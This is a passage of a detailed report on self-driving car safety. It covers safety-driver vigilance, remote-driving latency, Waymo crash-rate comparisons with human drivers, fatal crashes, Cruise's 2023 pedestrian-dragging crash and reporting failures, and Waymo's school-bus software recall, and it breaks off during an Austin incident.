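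The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and it treated her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people check a system less because it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber's management had made such a lapse more likely and its consequences worse. About five months earlier, the company had stopped putting a second operator in each vehicle. Cameras recorded its operators, but supervisors told investigators they rarely reviewed the video. Uber also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

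A vehicle with a poor supervisor is usually safer than one running the same software with no supervisor. Suppose an operator looks away a third of the time, at moments unrelated to the traffic. She is then watching during two of every three dangerous errors, and she will catch some of them. The software in the Tempe crash would also have hit the pedestrian with nobody in the driver's seat, so the crash is not evidence that human supervisors are useless, as people sometimes claim. Supervisors do cause some damage. One of Uber's operators had earlier swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

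The software may not stay the same when the driver is removed. Uber's one-second delay before braking was meant partly to let the operator take control, and a company that takes the driver out has to remove that kind of dependence first. After the crash, Uber restored Volvo's emergency braking, gradually eliminated the delay, put a second operator back in the vehicle and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

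### Driving from a distance

A remote driver has the same short time to react as a driver in the seat, but loses some of it while the camera picture arrives and the command travels back. The steering motor then takes time to turn the wheels. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) describes a test on a 5G mobile network in which researchers compared steering commands with the vehicle's response over about 250 seconds of driving. The delay was mostly low but peaked at 750 milliseconds, and they considered the system safe only below 20 km/h. In 750 milliseconds, a vehicle travels about 4 metres at 20 km/h, more than 10 metres at 50 km/h and about 22 metres at 65 mph.

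Much of that delay came from the vehicle's steering rather than the network, so a company can report a short network delay even if its vehicles respond late to the wheel.

Delay lengthens a vehicle's stopping distance by its speed multiplied by the delay, and it can also make steering unstable. A remote driver who sees the vehicle drift left turns right, sees no effect and turns further. By the time the video shows the vehicle responding, both corrections have reached the wheels and the vehicle is heading too far right. People can learn to allow for a constant delay by making a small correction and waiting, but they cannot do this if the delay keeps changing. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites several earlier studies which found that remote driving works better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones.

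The delay at which a person's driving starts to suffer is harder to determine. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports simulations in which the delay increased step by step, but a camera-based lane-keeping program did the steering. Unlike the program, a person may slow down or panic when the picture lags, so the two may fail at different delays. The limit of 20 km/h in the 5G test was the researchers' judgement about one vehicle, based on a few minutes of data. Neither result supports a general threshold such as "safe below 300 milliseconds", and any real threshold must depend on speed, traffic and the vehicle's steering.

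Remote drivers also have to understand the vehicle's surroundings, and in-car experiments give some idea of how long this takes. Liang and colleagues note that the time people need to get their hands back on the wheel changes little between situations, while the time before they consciously control the car varies a great deal. They also cite Gold and colleagues, whose drivers still understood the scene poorly with a 7-second time budget, even though they had been in the car throughout. A remote driver who joins by video has not seen the previous minute of the trip and cannot feel the car move, so she will probably need longer. Takeover times from simulators are best read as a lower limit for her, and they do not measure how often she would misunderstand the scene.

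### Why remote assistance is different

The results on delay do not directly apply to remote assistance, because the vehicle's own system still steers and brakes. If an assistant's advice arrives a second late, the passenger waits a second longer.

The vigilance results apply only partly to remote assistants, because each request alerts them that something needs attention. A remote supervisor who watches several vehicles on screens and must spot their mistakes without an alarm would have the same vigilance problem as a safety driver, with less information.

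The risk of misunderstanding a scene applies fully to remote assistants, who can give bad advice to a vehicle that is working properly. Investigators have examined a remote agent's mistake in Austin. Faster networks do not prevent such errors. For driverless taxis, it would be more useful to measure how often assistants choose the wrong answer, and how that changes when they feel pressed to clear a queue, than to run more experiments on delay.

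### Which tasks still need a person

Volunteers in all of these experiments know that something will happen before the session ends, which probably makes them perform better than they would on the road. Many experiments also test the same person repeatedly, and in Zhang and colleagues' data, people took over a second faster the second time. On the road, a supervisor may wait months for a dangerous error, and the NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare. Simulators can also make people perform worse, since nobody fears injury in one and some volunteers may try less hard than they would on a motorway.

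When software still makes frequent mistakes, the evidence favours having a person in the vehicle, because only someone already watching can catch an error that the system does not notice. One distracted operator provides little protection, so the evidence supports using two people, or one whose attention the company monitors in real time. As the software improves, each hour of supervision prevents fewer crashes and the supervisor becomes less attentive. Eventually the person adds very little protection, but takeover experiments cannot show when this happens, because it depends on how often the software errs.

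No human, on board or remote, can be relied on to prevent a crash when a hazard appears a second or two before impact, so the vehicle has to brake by itself. A remote assistant is better suited to helping a vehicle that has already slowed or stopped, for example by judging whether a road worker is waving it through. Remote driving has a narrower use than on-board supervision or remote assistance. The 5G test supports it for moving a vehicle at low speed, such as out of a blocked lane, but not for rescuing one in fast traffic.

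## Crash rates of driverless cars compared with human drivers

Comparing crash rates requires counts of crashes and miles driven for both driverless cars and human drivers. For human drivers, crash counts come from police records and mileage comes from government traffic estimates. In the United States, crash counts for driverless cars come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA under its 2021 Standing General Order. The order does not require companies to report mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a rate.

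The crash counts also cover different kinds of crashes. Until June 2025 the order covered almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers usually have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause at least $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. Police records leave out more than half of all US crashes and about a third of those with injuries. Raw counts therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

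### What a reasonable person would report

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with this problem by reading the reports one at a time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, paid for the study. IIHS is independent of Waymo, though Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with a group that included Waymo researchers to write a checklist of good practice for such comparisons.

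The researchers started with 1,692 reports covering July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, partly because Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since shut down, and its owner General Motors each reported the same crashes. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 in which the car was off the public road, a human was driving, or the event was too minor to count as a crash, such as a parking gate arm touching a car. They also dropped two incidents whose accounts were too incomplete to judge, leaving 736.

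For each of these crashes, three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, "absent expensive automation sensors and prominent names printed on the sides of vehicles". Crashes that set off an airbag always met this test, but those in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene usually did not. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both to be cautious. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

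Waymo's cars drove 49.957 million miles without a driver in that time, so their 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had about 901,500 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

The result depends heavily on the reasonable-person test. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes, and the researchers used the test to remove 308 of those 372. Without the test, Waymo's rate would be 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate. But Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly removed 139 crashes, almost half of the 308.

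Some of the crash reports mention the police, which allows a partial check. They mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged not reportable, 42% of those judged possibly reportable and 68% of those judged definitely reportable. If those shares also hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, the police were involved in about 82 of the 372, or 1.6 per million miles, which is still about 60% below the human rate.

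Another objection is that Waymo supplied the mileage. No regulator collects it nationally, and the researchers used the company's figures as reported. A modest error would change the result little. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, its rate would be 65% below the human rate instead of 68%. The difference would disappear only if the cars had driven fewer than 16 million miles, less than a third of the published total.

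### Differences between cities

The average hides large differences between the four cities in the IIHS study. Rates in the table are crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
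| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

Austin's figure is based on only two crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.4 and 13 per million miles, and it isn't evidence that Waymo drove worse there. San Francisco's smaller reduction is harder to dismiss, but it may be due to where Waymo drove. The human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself, where streets are busier.

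Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways at the time, so Teoh and colleagues removed motorway crashes and miles from the human data, but they could not match the remaining roads exactly. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo probably drove more on slow streets, where crashes are less likely to cause serious injury. However, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. If that is because Waymo drives more at night, when crash rates are higher, the comparison is unfair to Waymo. Nobody has published the mileage by speed limit or hour needed to settle either point.

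### Waymo's own comparisons

Waymo's researchers account for the choice of roads by dividing each city into small areas and weighting each area's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles in a busy district and twice in a quiet one. If Waymo drives 70% of its miles in the busy district and the rest in the quiet one, the human benchmark is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8 crashes per million miles, regardless of the citywide average.

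*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The human benchmark uses the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes with any injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more frequent than among human drivers.

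Waymo has since updated its figures to cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Its cars drove about 51 million of those miles in the final three months of that period, slightly more than in the whole IIHS study period. The crash numbers in the table are approximate, calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo published.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction |
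|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Waymo also reports 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 that injured a cyclist, where human drivers would have had 65. The IIHS study had found a slightly higher rate of cyclist crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, but it was based on only three cases. Waymo's result in Austin also changed with more miles. Over 21 million miles there, its injury-crash rate was 84% below the human benchmark.

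There were only three serious crashes, so chance could have affected the result. Allowing for that, the true reduction is probably between about 85% and 99%. Waymo confirms these cases by requesting police reports. If it cannot get a report in time, it marks the severity as unknown, so the count for recent months could still rise.

Waymo must report every alleged injury, but human drivers need not, so the company raises the injury crash figure for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison uses no correction and shows almost the same reduction, so under-reporting is unlikely to explain the result.

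The choice of human benchmark matters more. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure for the wider area is 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the busiest streets, where its cars drive, while the IIHS figure averages over the whole region. Waymo's latest rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below its own benchmark and about 64% below the corrected regional one. Waymo's benchmark better matches where the cars drive, but it needs mileage estimates for small areas, which are harder to check than regional totals.

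Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, both for its own fleet and for human drivers. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of human crashes by total miles and comparing the result with a driverless fleet's rate makes the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is relative to human drivers.

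All these benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which makes them the right comparison for estimating how injuries in a city would change if Waymo replaced a typical share of the driving there. They do not show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such people because nobody records how far they drive.

Waymo also chooses which outcomes to display, and reported that it had redesigned the page to focus on the most severe ones, though minor crashes remain in the downloadable data (Waymo, 2025). The comparison covers only surface streets, because the cars have not yet driven far enough on motorways for a separate result. It also excludes dangerous driving that does not cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. Driverless trucks have a separate and much shorter record.

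### Insurance claims

Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with crash reports. Someone whose car is damaged by a Waymo has a reason to file a claim, whether or not the police came and however the company describes the crash. In 2024, Di Lillo and colleagues compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin with claims involving human drivers. The study is not independent of Waymo, which conducted it with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

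According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Waymo faced nine claims for property damage and two for injury, 88% and 92% fewer than for human-driven vehicles in general. These percentages imply that human drivers would have produced about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Two injury claims are very few, but even allowing for chance, the reduction in injury claims was probably at least 70%.

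Waymo's cars are newer than most, and new cars have better brakes and more automatic safety equipment. The researchers therefore also compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so newer cars account for only a small part of the difference.

Insurance claims are also an imperfect measure because they mostly reflect crashes for which somebody thinks Waymo should pay, so they come closer to measuring blame than involvement. Claims for serious injuries may also take years to settle. And insurers classify human drivers by where they live, while robotaxis drive wherever passengers want to go. The researchers adjusted the benchmark by postal district, but this can match the two only approximately.

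### Comparing crashes without counting miles

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines what kinds of crashes automated cars have, rather than how often they crash, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. The paper, published in November with no stated funder, collects 2,450 separate incidents from federal reports up to August 2026. Jang compared only the 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with human crashes, because the national sample of police-reported human crashes ends in 2024.

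Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI language model, sorted the companies' written accounts into the crash types used in the national sample. Jang then tried several definitions of a crash serious enough to compare, and accepted a difference only if it appeared under all of them. Two differences met this test. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large.

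The finding on single-vehicle crashes is more secure than the one on turns across a path. The model tended to put too many crashes in the single-vehicle category, so correcting its errors makes the difference larger. The federal data provide no direct check on how well the model identified turns across a path, but it would have had to miss more than half of them for those errors alone to create the difference.

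The mix of crash types doesn't show how often cars crash. A fleet with half as many crashes of every type as human drivers would have the same mix as they do. A small share of single-vehicle crashes could mean that the cars rarely leave the road, or that they have many crashes of other kinds. The IIHS rates support the first explanation for Waymo, whose cars had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers.

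Jang also compared how often automated cars rear-ended other vehicles with how often they were rear-ended. They struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time one struck them. For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is 1, because every two-car rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck. The ratio was similar to that of automated cars in the IIHS data, where driverless Waymos rear-ended another vehicle twice and were rear-ended 13 times in two-vehicle crashes.

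Phantom braking, in which a car brakes abruptly for no good reason, could produce the same pattern, because other drivers would run into the car from behind. The IIHS study found that human drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended each other, though the interval around that estimate just includes no difference. Phantom braking may still cause individual crashes, but these figures provide no evidence that it makes Waymos more likely than other cars to be rear-ended.

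#### Cars towed for company reasons

Researchers often treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash, assuming that people drive a car away if they can. Jang found that this assumption fails for driverless fleets. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Damage cannot explain this difference, because the other vehicle usually hit the automated one while it was standing still. A company may tow a car with a scratched sensor because the car can no longer drive itself and nobody is aboard to drive it.

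Counting every tow as a sign of a serious crash badly distorts the comparison. Reversing crashes then appear to make up 10.3 times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained in the serious group, and sideswipes between vehicles going the same way fell from 2.2 times the human share to about a third of it. Tow counts cited as evidence that robotaxi crashes are severe may therefore reflect how the company collects its cars.

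#### Cars with nobody aboard

Unlike a human-driven car, a robotaxi between fares has no one inside who can get hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among crashes serious enough for the comparison, 66% of those with human drivers injured someone, compared with 28% of driverless crashes. When the driverless car was carrying passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Jang cautions that trips with and without passengers may also differ in route, time and speed.

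The absence of passengers in some cars appears to explain much less than 42% of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes. In the IIHS data, 15 of the 33 driverless Waymos with people aboard were in crashes with a known or possible injury, compared with 6 of the 31 empty ones. If the empty cars had been in such crashes as often as the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 of these crashes instead of 21, and Waymo's rate would be 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so the airbag comparison avoids most of this problem.

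Having fewer people in crashes is a benefit, but empty miles also add traffic. If half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, it drives two miles for every mile a passenger travels. An injury-crash rate that is 82% lower per mile is then 64% lower per passenger trip, if the trip replaces one in a private car. Waymo does not publish the share of its miles that are empty, so the actual reduction per trip is unknown.

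### What the federal reports leave out

Much of this research depends on accounts written by the companies, and Jang found that their wording can influence a reader. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The language model, working from the company's account, classified only 7 of them that way, despite instructions to ignore blame. Jang used the contact records instead for the rear-end comparison.

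The accounts also leave out facts that appear elsewhere in the same report. In 46% of the crashes for which a report named a police agency, the account didn't mention police involvement and gave no other reason to think the crash had to be reported. For crashes with an airbag deployment, the figure was 18%. Companies black out parts of nearly every account, and sometimes the entire account. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to forbid companies from blacking out entire accounts.

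Companies code driverless crashes differently. Waymo enters "none" as the type of operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting only the reports marked "none" for 2021 to 2024 therefore gives 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. The form also does not distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. Since June 2025 the order has used a damage threshold closer to that of the police. This will make future comparisons easier, but a drop in reported crashes after that date may reflect only the new rule.

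### Companies that publish no mileage

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, accounts for 53 of the 736 crashes in the IIHS study, and the researchers judged 10 of those possibly reportable to the police. They classed none of the 53 as driverless, so the count covers only cars with people supervising them. The count alone doesn't give a crash rate even for those cars, because the rate also depends on how many miles they drove.

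No comparable driverless crash rate exists for Tesla. The company opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, and began with an employee in the passenger seat. Calculating a rate would require counting crashes separately for trips with and without that employee, then dividing each count by the mileage of those trips. Miles that Tesla owners drive while supervising the car's driving software cannot be used instead. IIHS says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that without mileage it is impossible to know how common crashes are for companies other than Waymo.

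Waymo's crash record doesn't show how safe other companies' driverless cars are. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that the IIHS researchers thought might be reportable, nearly all of them in 2023. Side-on collisions made up 29% of these, compared with 17% of Waymo's. The researchers thought Cruise's car was or may have been the main contributor in 22% of its crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. Much of the difference may come from where the cars drove, since 78% of Cruise's crashes were in San Francisco. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can say whether it crashed more often than Waymo. If a regulator required every operator to report its driverless miles by month and place, as Teoh and colleagues recommend, it could answer that question for any company within weeks.

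### Who caused the crashes, and how many people died

Crash rates include every collision, whoever caused it. In the IIHS data, the researchers thought Waymo's car was the main contributor in 5 of its 64 driverless crashes and possibly in 5 more. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed Waymo's accounts of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. The newsletter's earlier review of 45 cases, *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, included three in which a passenger opened a door into someone's path, which a human taxi driver might have prevented with a warning. Both reviews relied on Waymo's own accounts, so they probably favour the company somewhat.

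At least three people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymos by December 2026. According to the available accounts, a human driver or rider made the first mistake in each crash.

The earliest, on 19 January 2025, was the first fatal US collision involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat, Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area. An empty Waymo had stopped at a red light in San Francisco with another car behind it. A speeding SUV hit the line of vehicles, killing one person and injuring five, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*.

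In Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025, an empty Waymo slowed to turn right and let a pedestrian cross. A motorcyclist hit its rear left corner and fell into the next lane, according to the federal report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that another car ran over the rider less than a second later and drove off. Waymo supplied the account of how its car behaved.

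The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. Police said a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Other crashes critically injured people whose outcomes are not public. Waymo said that a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian in July 2026 and then swerved across the road into a Waymo, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). In Phoenix on 16 November, an oncoming car hit a Waymo stopped at an intersection, and the oncoming car's driver suffered life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

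These cases are too few to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to tell, and it publishes no separate result for deaths. The IIHS figures allow a rough estimate. Human drivers in the four urban areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars were involved in at least two, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, in the cities and period that its comparison covers. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human rate, there would still be a 6% chance of two or fewer.

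The rule of three works only when there have been no deaths, so it no longer applies. Human drivers would have about nine fatal crashes in 410 million miles. If Waymo reached about that distance with three, the chance of a count that low would be only about 2% if its cars had the same fatal crash rate as human drivers. At its spring 2026 pace, the fleet would reach that distance by early 2027.

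## What crash and defect investigations found

Crash rates show how often a fleet has collisions, but not why. Investigators can often find the cause, because a driverless car records its speed, its camera images and what its software detected. But they study only cases where something has gone wrong, so a few investigations cannot show how common a fault is.

In the United States, NHTSA investigates possible defects and can require a recall. The NTSB looks for causes and makes nonbinding recommendations. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the NTSB's final reports to take 12 to 24 months, so its findings on two Waymo cases from January 2026 are still preliminary.

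### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi waited at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both drove across the junction towards a crosswalk, which a woman had entered against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

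The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's analysis with a law firm's report into a single timeline.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk, with the robotaxi at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane, with the robotaxi at about 13.5 mph |
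| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her, and she stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

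The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman points out that California law tells drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that could meet, but it did not account for a possible collision. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. The robotaxi finally braked for an unidentified object in its lane.

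Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Hardly any human could have reacted in the 0.78 seconds available. But the first collision happened in plain view more than two seconds earlier, and Exponent accepted that some drivers would have braked or swerved then. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react to that collision and then braked hard would have stopped about 7 metres short of where the robotaxi hit her. A computer's faster reactions are therefore not enough to establish whether it or a human driver would have done better here.

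The dragging had a different cause. The woman was so low and close to the car that its body hid much of her from the lidar, and the software misread the collision as a side impact. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance news site, reports that Exponent's analysis also found that the software failed to locate the woman and was wrong about the car's own location. The car responded by pulling out of traffic, starting a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. A camera on its left side showed her legs throughout. The car stopped again only because a wheel was slipping against her body, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

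Exponent identified no failed hardware or software. The problem was what engineers call a functional insufficiency, in which a system works as intended but its design cannot cope with the situation. The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. That would have suited a car with a scraped door, but it was the wrong response to a collision with a person whose position the software had not determined.

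Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging the pedestrian. If the software had waited for their approval before moving, they could have kept the car where it was. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recommends that cars wait for such approval after any crash with a pedestrian. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have wanted its cars to clear the road quickly because it had faced heavy criticism for blocking streets, though he has no direct evidence of the designers' motives. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that the remote staff did.

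A driver on board would very probably have prevented the dragging. Exponent concluded that an attentive person would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. It told NHTSA that after a collision the software could make a car pull over when it should stay still, including when a pedestrian was low on the ground in its path. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total. One such crash in that distance is consistent with a true rate anywhere between one per 900,000 miles and one per 200 million, so it gives little indication of how often the fault would injure someone.

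### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told officials, and Cruise (2024) published the report. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Staff met several agencies that day, planning to play a video of the whole event and let officials ask about it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud.

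Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that day. But its written report, due within one day under the Standing General Order, covered events only up to the car's first stop, as did the report it filed on 11 October. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise first described the dragging in such a report on 3 November. By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended the company's driverless permits. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise later cut its workforce by 24%.

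Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but none of the regulators' officials. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) adds that General Motors was also a client, and that the firm left out General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine, on top of a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if the company complied with the terms of the agreement.

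The omission matters for anyone who relies on company reports. Cruise reported the crash on time, so a crash count would still have included it, but a researcher who read the written account to learn what the car had done wrong would have missed the most important part.

NHTSA's order also required Cruise to report its mileage by postal district, whether each car had a safety driver, and traffic violations, including any that Cruise observed but police did not cite. NHTSA can evidently obtain such figures, at least as part of a settlement, though they are missing for most other companies.

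### A school-bus fault that came with an update

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to let children on or off. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an inquiry on 17 October, described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

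Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because a car waiting for a school bus could drive on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After the release, a waiting car could calculate that it was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road.

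Like Cruise's pull-over, this feature was meant to keep traffic moving but acted at the wrong moment. Companies have good reason to build such features, given the complaints about robotaxis blocking fire engines. But in both cases, the software prioritized clearing the road over staying still for a person who might be hurt. Waymo's fix prioritized staying still for school buses.

Waymo's August 2025 release introduced a fault that could not have appeared in the more than 100 million miles its cars had driven by July. The company distributed the release widely in mid-September and finished replacing it on 17 November. At two million miles a week, its cars drove about 18 million miles between those dates. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

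#### Whether human drivers do better

Waymo said its November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman's rough calculation, however, suggests that Waymo's cars broke school-bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers.

Settling this would require dividing the number of violations by the number of times a car encountered a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for a count of these encounters for each car in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but neither NHTSA nor Waymo has published it.

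The count of violations is incomplete too. By early December the Austin school district had documented 19, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. Koopman attributes most of the difference to the cameras on Austin's buses, whereas Atlanta relies on people who happen to be watching. Los Angeles' school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations. Waymo's cars may have committed fewer violations there, or nobody may have recorded them. Austin's cameras also film human drivers, so it is possible to compare the two groups fairly there if the comparison accounts for how often each encounters a bus.

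The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to ask whether the company would comply. Waymo refused the district's request, according to Koopman. He argues that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. He also argues that states should consider a points system for driverless fleets, like those used for human drivers.

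The comparison is complicated because two million miles a week is about what 8,700 people drive if each covers 12,000 miles a year. If that many people committed a few dozen violations between them, hardly any would lose their licences. But the vehicles in a fleet, unlike those drivers, all share a fault that an engineer could correct, and keeping a fleet off the road for a few hours a day is much less drastic than banning it.

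### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Traffic in both directions had to stop because the street has two through-lanes each way and no central divider. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

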